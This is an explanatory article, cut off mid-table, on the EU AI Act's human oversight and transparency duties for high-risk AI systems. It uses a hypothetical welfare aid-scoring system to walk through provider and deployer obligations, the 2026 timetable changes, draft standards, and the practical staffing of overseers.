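# Human oversight and transparency duties for AI systems, from design to retirement

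## What are human oversight and transparency duties, and who owes them?

Human oversight duties are legal rules requiring that people be able to follow what an AI system does, judge whether its output is right, and correct or stop it. Transparency duties require that people receive information about a system, such as how often it errs or the fact that they are dealing with one. Many AI laws contain both. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is among the most detailed. Lawmakers adopted it in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026, before most of its oversight rules had begun to apply.

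### An aid-scoring system and the people around it

Suppose a software company builds a system to assess applications for social aid. The system compares each application with tax and housing records and gives a numerical score for how likely the applicant is to be eligible. A city's welfare office buys the system, and a caseworker there sees the score next to the file before granting or refusing the aid.

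The company is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the Act, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. The city is the deployer, defined there as the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. One organisation can hold both roles. If the city had commissioned the software and run it under its own name, it would owe the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

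The caseworker is the overseer, the person the deployer has assigned to oversee the system. The applicant is the affected person, someone subject to a decision that the system's output helps to make, and may never see the system. The Act's list of definitions had 68 entries in 2024, but it does not define "affected person" or "human oversight", so what counts as oversight depends on the Act's individual articles, on technical standards and eventually on the courts.

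The Act places its duties on "operators", which include providers and deployers but not their individual employees. So the city, not the caseworker, is responsible under the Act for making sure the caseworker has the training and authority to question a score. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes six primary categories of actor in Article 3, including importers and distributors, but providers and deployers have nearly all the oversight and transparency duties.

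Most of the oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in a use or product that the Act lists as posing serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. One list covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys. The other, *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), covers uses in eight areas, including biometrics, hiring, policing and the courts. Aid scoring falls under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Lawmakers included these systems because people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 58*).

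A system stays on the list even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit as high-risk. Software that flags applications for a closer look is also high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Software that only routes applications to the right desk is not on the list. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler is on the list but exempt from the high-risk duties, because its task is narrow and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Human review helps a provider claim this exemption only if the system's own role is small, so it does not help with a system that scores applicants' eligibility.

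The duties also apply at every stage of the system's life: design, testing, release, use, modification and retirement. During design, the company decides whether the caseworker's screen will show the reasons for a score. Once the system is in use, the city may notice that self-employed applicants get unusually low scores, and the company may retrain the system in response. When the city switches the system off years later, some applicants it scored may still be contesting their refusals.

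### Three forms of oversight

"Oversight" can describe quite different jobs. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect, so the caseworker reads every file and confirms or replaces the score. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. The welfare office might let the system approve clear cases automatically while a supervisor watches refusal rates and samples files. The widest form, human in command, covers whether and how the organisation uses the system. The head of the office or the city council makes that decision and can stop the system's use.

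Each arrangement catches errors that the others tend to miss. A caseworker can see that the system has overlooked a child in one household, but can't easily see that refusals have risen across a whole district, since each file may look plausible by itself. The supervisor can see that rise but would miss the overlooked child. Neither can do much if scoring was a poor idea from the start, for instance because eligibility depends on facts that no database holds.

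Approving every output is also the hardest form of oversight to sustain. A caseworker who must clear 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, can turn approval into a formality. Article 14, the Act's central provision on oversight, requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but does not prescribe a single form.

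### Three audiences for information

Transparency duties differ according to who receives the information. Deployers need to know what a system is for, how well it performs and where it fails, and the provider must tell them in the instructions for use. People who interact with a system or see its output need to know that they are talking to a machine, or that AI generated the picture they are looking at. Article 50 of the Act covers this group. When a system helps make a decision about someone, that person needs to know that the system was involved, what part it played, and how to contest the result.

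An applicant can belong to one or two of these audiences. Someone who types questions into a chatbot on the welfare office's website should be told that it is a chatbot. That notice does not reach an applicant who sends in a paper form and never uses any software, even though the scoring system processes the form.

Oversight and transparency depend on each other. A caseworker who can override an applicant's score of 43 needs to know what the number measures, how often it is wrong for people with irregular incomes, and which records were missing. Without that information, the caseworker can only accept the score or guess. Likewise, telling applicants that software scored their applications does not protect them unless an official has the authority, time and information to reopen their files.

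### From data protection law to the AI Act

Both duties are much older than current AI systems. France's data protection act of 1978 barred public bodies and companies from using an automated profile as the sole basis for a decision that judged a person's conduct. It also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended similar rules to the other member states, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept them. These laws targeted solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. They largely left open what a person involved in a decision had to know or be able to do.

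In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The first of their seven requirements was human agency and oversight, and another was transparency. The guidelines also described the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command forms of oversight. In May the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles under which people should be able to understand and challenge an AI system's outcome, with safeguards such as a capacity for human determination. Neither document was binding. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* points out that the AI Act explicitly builds on the expert group's guidelines. For high-risk systems, the Act turned the oversight and transparency requirements into legal duties enforceable by fines.

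### What applies when

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. The European Parliament and Council changed that schedule in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin. The table shows the law as of December 2026, based on the amended text on EUR-Lex.

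| Applies from | What applies | Date before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy of staff, most prohibited practices | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50: notices about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition; machine-readable marking by newly released generative systems | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
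| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III), including aid scoring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for public authorities' systems released before those duties began, if their design has not changed significantly | Unchanged |

Machinery is a partial exception among the regulated products. The amendment moved it out of the Act's main high-risk regime, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

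National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations not to treat the amendment as a general pause, because most of the notice duties stayed on schedule. Most notice duties therefore apply before the oversight duties. The chatbot on the welfare office's website has had to identify itself as AI since August 2026. The city's duty to assign competent overseers to the scoring system, and the company's duty to supply the information those overseers need, begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an applicant who suspects their score was badly supervised must rely mainly on data protection law and ordinary rights of appeal.

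### Why the high-risk dates moved, and what critics said

The European Parliament and Council explained in the amendment's recitals that they acted because technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. Without one, a provider has to work out alone what "effective" oversight requires and hope that a regulator agrees. The lawmakers concluded that keeping to August 2026 would have raised the cost of compliance too far.

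In November 2025, the Commission had first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it issued a decision confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

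The amendment also weakened some of the surrounding duties. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to make informed use of AI systems. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. The law firm Cooley reads this as a lighter burden of proof for individual organisations, though the underlying duty remains. Public information will also be delayed. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission will not set up the EU register of high-risk systems until the second half of 2027.

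In January 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked lawmakers to keep the original timetable for certain obligations, such as transparency, and to keep other delays short. In their joint opinion, available on dataprotection.ro, they accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective". Lawmakers still delayed the high-risk transparency rules, including the provider's duty to inform deployers, along with the rest.

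Rights groups went further and asked Parliament to reject the whole amendment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, argued that the answer to late standards was faster guidance and better-funded authorities, not postponing safeguards in welfare, policing and schools. The groups added that the delay would not bring legal certainty, since companies and public bodies still had to prepare. This last argument is weaker, because preparing for a fixed date is much easier with standards than without them, provided the standards arrive.

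The critics' most serious complaint is that some systems may never have to comply. The high-risk duties apply to a system released before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the amendment's recital 39, this exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, provided at least one unit was lawfully on the market before that date. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system released before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the timetable gives companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early.

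The 2024 Act already exempted existing systems. The amendment extended the exemption to every listed high-risk system first released in the 16 months between the old date and the new one. For aid scoring, the exemption ends by 2 August 2030, when systems intended for public authorities must comply. A welfare office that put its system into service in November 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before the Act's oversight duties applied. A private employer with an unchanged hiring system has no such deadline.

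Few providers leave their software unchanged for years, so the number of systems that stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. The 2024 Act's recitals equate the phrase with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Systems released before the deadline never had to undergo that check, so regulators will lack that baseline for judging later changes.

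## What must a provider build so that people can oversee a high-risk system?

If the software gives a caseworker no reasons for a score, or no way to enter a different decision, the welfare office cannot make up for that with training. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to make oversight possible before the system reaches a deployer. The July 2026 amendment delayed the date the article starts to apply but did not change its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

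### Purpose and proportion

Under the first paragraph, the provider must design and develop a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, including by giving it suitable interface tools such as screens, alarms and controls. The Act does not define "effectively" or set a way to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting difficulty: checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments take far more resources and their results depend on context. For example, a checklist can confirm that the caseworker's screen has an override button, but finding out whether caseworkers press it when the score is wrong requires a trial with them.

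The aim, stated in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For instance, the company can foresee that a busy office will refuse everyone who scores below 50, even if the manual describes the score as advice.

Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It does not make up for a poor system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers practice rather than law, makes the same point. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors had too little time or understanding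 of the system to challenge it.

The proportionality rule in the third paragraph requires stronger controls for a system that refuses aid by itself than for one that recommends a refusal to a caseworker. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the company might build the aid-scoring software to block a refusal while an applicant's tax record is missing, or specify that the city should have a second caseworker reread a sample of refusals every week.

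Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before release, so telling customers to "ensure appropriate human supervision" is not enough. The article allows "either one or both" types, so a provider could apparently leave all the measures to the deployer, and written instructions are cheaper than software. *Recital 73* suggests that the provider should build some measures in. Where appropriate, the measures should guarantee that the system has operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. But recitals only help courts interpret the Act and do not create duties, so it remains unclear how much a provider may leave to its customers.

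### Understanding the system and its output

The fourth paragraph lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance.

A single accuracy figure would not satisfy this requirement, though it might appear to. Suppose the aid-scoring system is right about 95% of employees but only 60% of self-employed people, who make up a tenth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which gives a caseworker no reason to doubt a self-employed applicant's score. Separate error rates for each group would provide that reason, as would a list of situations in which nobody has tested the system and a display that compares this month's refusals with the usual level.

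Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses a similar aid-granting system as an example in its guide to Article 14. It recommends giving officials plain-language information on how accurately the system predicts hardship and whether similar families get similar predictions. Technical staff should get the same information in technical terms. Software can collect much of this automatically, but *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, stresses that a person still has to interpret it.

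Knowing a system's limits doesn't help much if the system keeps working beyond them. The TechDispatch report warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still not hand the case to a person, because nobody built a handover mechanism. The report suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The provider should therefore write down when the system must hand over a case and test that it does.

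The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Examples of the system's own past mistakes would help more than a permanent banner saying that AI can be wrong.

Overseers must also be able to interpret an output correctly, so the screen must explain a score as well as display it. AESIA recommends explaining the general picture before the individual case, and using counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result. Next to a score of 43, the screen might show that the score would have been 58 if the applicant's March payslip had been on file. A caseworker can check that against the payslip.

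A fluent explanation can seem helpful but lead people to worse decisions. The Supervisor's report describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The explanation presumably made the recommendation look sound without giving them a way to find the error.

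This also affects which model the provider chooses. According to TechDispatch, many scholars prefer models that people can read directly, such as rule sets and small decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. Tools that explain a more complex model afterwards have limits. Article 14 does not prohibit complex models, but a provider who picks one must do more to show that a caseworker can interpret its scores.

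### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define these verbs, but in their ordinary sense they describe different actions, and each needs different software.

Disregarding a score means deciding as if it did not exist. The caseworker sets the 43 aside, reads the file and reaches a decision, which may match the one the system suggested. The software must therefore let the caseworker complete a file without using the score. If a later step still uses the 43, for example to choose which recipients to investigate for fraud, the caseworker has not really disregarded it.

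Overriding an output means replacing it with a different decision, as when the system recommends refusing aid and the caseworker grants it. The software has to accept the new decision, pass it on to the payment system and keep the next automatic update from restoring the old recommendation. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's decision, so that others can later see where they differed.

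Reversing an output means undoing it after it has taken effect. Suppose the system cuts off a family's payments on Monday and a supervisor notices the mistake on Thursday. Besides changing the entry from "refused" to "granted", someone must restore the payments, pay the arrears and correct any other office's records that copied the refusal. The provider therefore needs to keep the earlier state of the file and a record of where each output went. Software cannot undo some effects, such as an eviction caused by the missed payments. If the provider knows that an output is hard to reverse, it has a strong reason to require approval before the output takes effect.

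An override button may be too hard to use in practice. If accepting a score takes one click but rejecting it takes a two-page form and a manager's approval, the software favours acceptance. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used a profiling system that sorted jobseekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result but could rarely do so effectively, which TechDispatch attributes to heavy workloads, little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and managers who sometimes discouraged or banned overrides. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. A provider could have improved the presentation and supplied the guidance, though it could not have fixed the workloads.

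### Why a stop button is not enough

The last of the five abilities is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state, meaning one in which the stopped system causes no further harm. Cutting the power is usually easy, but it is much harder to work out what should happen next.

AESIA's other example, a smart insulin pump, shows the problem. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and pumps generally deliver a fast-acting kind that wears off within hours. If the pump is giving too much, stopping it may save the patient's life, but if it stays off, their blood sugar rises. Within hours, this can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

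The right safe state therefore depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor overstates the patient's blood sugar, so the software calculates too large a dose. One option is to cut off the software but keep the pump running at a low background rate that the doctor set in advance, while an alarm prompts the patient to take a manual reading. If that reading is already dangerously low, even the background rate may be too much, and the pump should pause. If the motor has failed, the pump can't deliver insulin at all, so the patient needs an alarm loud enough to wake them and a spare insulin pen. The provider has to go through such faults one by one, choose a safe state for each, and test that the pump reaches it, because a stop button alone does not make the pump compliant.

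AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process. Its pump example does not address what the patient should receive while the system is off. The example relies instead on a doctor to validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient fills the pump. That works for a slow pump, but many automated pumps adjust delivery every few minutes, day and night, and no doctor could approve every change. For those pumps, the provider would need constraints of the kind in Recital 73, such as a maximum hourly dose that the dosing software cannot raise. People would then set the limit and respond to alarms instead of approving doses.

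Handing control back to a person can also be unsafe. In 2009, ice on the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disengage. The pilots, who according to TechDispatch lacked adequate training for flying manually in such conditions, failed to recognise a stall, and all 228 people on board died. A provider that counts "human takes control" as a safe state needs evidence that the human can take control in the time available.

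Stopping the aid-scoring system raises the same problem, though the harm comes more slowly. If renewals depend on a fresh score, switching off the software could leave families without money. A safer stop procedure would keep existing payments going, send new applications to caseworkers in order of arrival and mark any files the system had only partly processed.

### Two people for each biometric match

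Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium lawfully uses cameras to look for people it has banned, its staff cannot turn a visitor away because of a match until two of them have each confirmed it.

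*Recital 73* justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a false match, but makes it fairly easy to meet. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may operate the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to log each verification automatically.

However, two log entries do not prove that two people judged independently. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match will find it easier to agree. The Supervisor's report distinguishes sequential review, where the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. Sequential review allows more reflection, but the first judgment can influence the second. Article 14 requires "separate" verification without specifying either kind. Parallel review fits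 that word better, and a provider can build it by hiding each reviewer's answer until both have submitted theirs.

The two-person check is not required for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception depends on the law, so a police force cannot decide this for itself. Lawmakers can therefore remove the second check where a false match may do the most harm, by leading to arrest or deportation. The rest of Article 14 still applies. A provider that sells to police forces in several countries will probably have to build the two-person check and let customers switch it off where the law allows.

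Providers should be careful with AESIA's account of which systems the rule covers. The agency describes identification as a search through an entire population and calls matching within a specific group "recognition", which it places outside the rule. But the Act's definition of biometric identification refers to comparison with people stored in a database and sets no minimum size, so a stadium's list of 200 banned visitors would also count as a database.

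### From legal text to engineering tasks

Article 14 leaves many practical questions open, such as how quickly an overseer must be able to react. At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-3, to answer them. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft is not specific to any sector.

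The draft only recently became a separate document. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed only logging under that number. Older guides that cite prEN 18229-1 for oversight therefore now point to the wrong part.

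DIN, the German standards institute, sells the oversight draft from about €105 and publishes its contents list for free in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which questions a provider will have to work through, but not which answers the draft accepts. The aid and pump examples below do not come from the draft.

The provider starts with specific risk scenarios, such as "a self-employed applicant is refused because last year's tax return has not arrived". From this, the provider can work out what needs to be detected and who needs to detect it, whereas "the score may be wrong" is too vague to design for. The draft's next heading is "Reaction timeframe", which presumably concerns how long an overseer has to act before harm occurs. If refusal letters go out at six each evening, a caseworker has until then to correct that day's errors. An overseer may have only minutes to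 stop a pump that is about to deliver an overdose. The draft also has a clause on cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time, so some systems are evidently expected to be too fast for their overseers.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. The table shows how each might work.

| Category in the draft | Aid-scoring system | Insulin pump | Main weakness |
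|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A supervisor rereads a weekly sample of refusals | A doctor reviews a month of doses at a check-up | The harm may already have happened |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The system holds a refusal when income records conflict | An alarm sounds when blood sugar falls quickly | It misses problems that the system cannot detect |
| Continuous monitoring | A supervisor watches live refusal rates by district | A nurse watches readings on a hospital ward | Attention fades when errors are rare |

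How quickly a person must step in limits the choice of review. Weekly review may be enough for an error that the office can correct with a back payment, but it comes too late to prevent an overdose. Reviewing only a sample leaves out most people, and the TechDispatch report points out that errors in their files may go unnoticed, particularly if the system performs worse for one group. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

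AESIA is more sceptical of checks after the event. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. Its guide also says that checking every action is often impossible at high volume. The draft's categories could help with this conflict, since a provider might have a person approve refusals in advance and review grants later. This would suit the aid system reasonably well, because wrongly refusing a family usually does more harm than overpaying one.

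Another heading is "Overload and conflict," and the provider needs to consider overload during design. Suppose the aid system handles 2,000 applications a day and sends an alert for 5% of them. If each of those 100 alerts takes 12 minutes to examine, they need 20 hours of work a day. Two overseers working eight hours each can provide only 16, so the backlog grows by about 20 alerts a day. The provider can make the alerts more selective, shorten the work that each one requires, or tell the city that it needs a third overseer. If the alerts are more selective, the system will flag fewer genuine errors.

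The draft also limits what a provider can leave to its customers. Its section on measures for deployers includes clauses on the conditions for using those measures and on "limitations on residual risk". These clauses may narrow the choice that Article 14 appears to give providers with the words "either one or both", but it is unclear from the headings by how much. Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition each have a separate clause, which suggests that a single cancel button will not be enough. For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent.

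### What providers can rely on now

The draft's public enquiry, which was open to comments from interested parties, ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. A draft can fail at this stage. A related one on quality management drew 1,288 comments and did not win enough support from national members in January 2026, ETUC reported. If members approve the oversight draft, CEN and CENELEC must still deal with the comments and publish a final version. The European Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, an authority that doubts a provider who followed it has to prove that the system does not comply, but a provider who follows only the draft does not get this protection.

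ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105. It covers human control and monitoring and extends an earlier document on controlling automated AI systems. The draft was open for comment until February 2026. The guidance is for organisations of every type, but following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

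For now, AESIA's guide is probably the fullest official advice on Article 14. The agency developed it with companies in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme for trying out the Act's requirements under supervision, and revised it in December 2025. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once lawmakers had adopted the amendment. Most usefully, the guide divides the work between deployer and provider. The deployer decides how much autonomy to give the system in its process, and the provider builds the controls needed for that level. The provider also supplies the monitoring interface and guidance on governance, which the deployer adapts to its own organisation. Training should end with an assessment, and both sides should take particular care when the data or model is updated.

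The guide is weaker on proof that oversight works. It lists 32 documents for providers and deployers to prepare, and the provider is wholly or partly responsible for 21 of them. But 24 of the 32 cover compliance with other articles, such as those on data, logging and cybersecurity. Only one, a manual for a test mode that produces deliberate errors, directly concerns whether overseers notice when the system is wrong.

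## What must the organisation using the system do?

A provider can supply an override button, but only the deployer can give a caseworker the time and authority to use it. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out deployers' duties. The European Parliament and Council did not change its wording in July 2026, and it applies to the city's aid-scoring system from 2 December 2027.

### Instructions, input data and monitoring

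The first paragraph of *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions warn that scores are unreliable for people who arrived in the country within the past year, the city needs a rule that sends those files to a caseworker without a score, and someone to check that staff follow it. Putting the manual on the intranet would not be enough. The instructions also limit how the city can use the score. If the company supplied it for judging eligibility, the city can't use it to choose families for fraud investigations.

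Deployers must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that they control it. The city controls its own housing records. If its housing office enters new tenancies three months late, the system will use the old rent to assess people who have just moved, and the city has to fix that or work around it. The city cannot correct the tax authority's records, but it probably controls which year's records it loads. The Act leaves such cases open to argument.

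The city must then monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). After a serious incident, the city must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, so a run of discriminatory refusals could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

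The threshold for suspension is fairly low. If 30 of the 40 self-employed people refused aid in March won their appeals, the city would not have to establish why before reporting the problem and switching the system off. But staff would then have to handle every file without the software, and an office with no plan for that has a reason to avoid looking for problems. The city should decide beforehand who can order a suspension and how staff will process applications during it.

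Some deployers have lighter duties. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Public authorities have an extra duty not to use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database. Article 26 also covers log retention and notices to workers and affected people.

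### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, these deployers include public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Companies that use AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, must also carry out the assessment. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring system does not have to, although hiring is on the same list of high-risk uses.

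The city has to describe the process in which it will use the scores, how long and how often it will use them, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but does not need the authority's approval to start. The passage on oversight is the natural place for staffing figures, and a city that says a caseworker reviews every recommendation ought to be able to state how many minutes each review takes.

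Since the amendment, deployers can refer to or copy relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data. The Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template that allows this. Reusing this material avoids duplicate work, but an assessment written mainly about data security may contain little about what happens to a family wrongly refused aid.

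Many of the people who will fill in the questionnaire may not know how to answer it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), found that many in the field did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Its study used 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviewees included providers, deployers and experts in areas such as public benefits, employment and asylum. That is too few interviews to establish how common the problem is across Europe, but they suggest that a template alone won't solve it. FRA also cautioned against treating human oversight as a blanket solution, since overseers may rely too much on a system or miss its mistakes. A city would be treating it as one if it entered "human oversight"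 on the form as the remedy for every risk.

### Choosing and training overseers

The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For aid scoring, competence has to cover both the rules on aid, which a data analyst may not know, and the system's known weaknesses, which an experienced caseworker may not know. The provider may have to help. In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), VDE, a German engineering association, expects the future European standard to cover competency requirements for overseers as part of the instructions for use.

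The Act does not define "support". Its ordinary meaning would cover enough time, access to the underlying records and a specialist to call when a score makes no sense. But Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and the Act sets no ratio of overseers to cases. An authority that thought an office was badly understaffed would have to rely on the word "support" and on the provider's instructions.

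The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is broader and weaker. It binds providers and deployers of any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk, and covers everyone who operates or uses the system on their behalf. According to Cuatrecasas, the original proposal for the amendment would have dropped this duty and left the Commission and member states to encourage literacy, but in March 2026 Parliament insisted on keeping a duty to "support" it. Lawmakers softened the duty, according to Recital 8 of the amending regulation, because a strict one did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

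Deployers must still adapt their measures to what their staff already know and to the people they use the system on. A general video about chatbots would poorly prepare caseworkers to decide whether a family gets aid. Article 4's softer wording also does not apply to Article 26. Suppose the city runs a sound course on the scoring system and half the caseworkers fail the final test. The city may have satisfied Article 4, which does not require it to guarantee anyone's level of literacy. If it then assigns those caseworkers to oversee the system, it breaches Article 26, because they lack the necessary competence.

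### Authority when a manager counts overrides

Authority is harder to verify than training. For example, a junior caseworker's job description might let her replace any recommendation, while her manager receives a monthly table of overrides per employee. If she has overridden 12% of recommendations, against an office average of 4%, and the manager asks her to explain, she will probably hesitate to disagree with a score the following month, even though her formal authority hasn't changed. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch report lists common assumptions about oversight that deserve questioning, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide.

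The manager can learn little from the table alone. The caseworker may handle more self-employed applicants, for whom the system performs badly. She may read files more carefully than her colleagues, or she may be wrong. To find out, someone has to reread the files, including those in which caseworkers accepted the recommendation. Wrong scores that everyone accepts don't appear in a count of overrides, so an override rate close to zero needs explaining as much as a high one.

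*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an account by Sterz and colleagues in which oversight is effective only if the person has the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 26 covers the first two fairly directly through authority, competence and training, and "support" might cover the third. It does not mention motivation, the condition that a manager's targets affect most.

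A daily quota can cause the same harm even if no one mentions overrides. Suppose a manager expects a caseworker to finish 100 files in a seven-hour day, and a proper check takes six minutes while accepting a recommendation after a glance takes one. To meet the quota, she can properly check at most 64 files and has to glance at the other 36. The office has in effect decided that more than a third of its files won't get a proper check, and it leaves her to choose which ones.

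To give her real authority, the city would need to let her decide without a manager's prior approval. It should judge her on the quality of a sample of her decisions, in both directions, and tell her whom to contact if she thinks the system should be suspended. The AI Act does not expressly protect her if the city punishes her for overriding. It extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but replacing a score is ordinary casework, not a report of a breach. She would have to rely on national employment or civil service law.

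### Four hundred recommendations a day

Suppose the aid office receives 400 recommendations a day and has one overseer, who works seven hours. That leaves 63 seconds for each recommendation. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking all 400 takes 40 hours a day. That is the work of 5.7 overseers, so the office needs six on duty. If it opens 250 days a year and each employee works 215 of them after leave and sickness, it needs seven on the payroll.

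The alternative is to choose which cases to check. Suppose 120 of the 400 recommendations are refusals and 12 of those refusals are wrong.

| Choice | Overseers on duty | Proper checks a day | Wrong refusals that get a proper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at everything | 1 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
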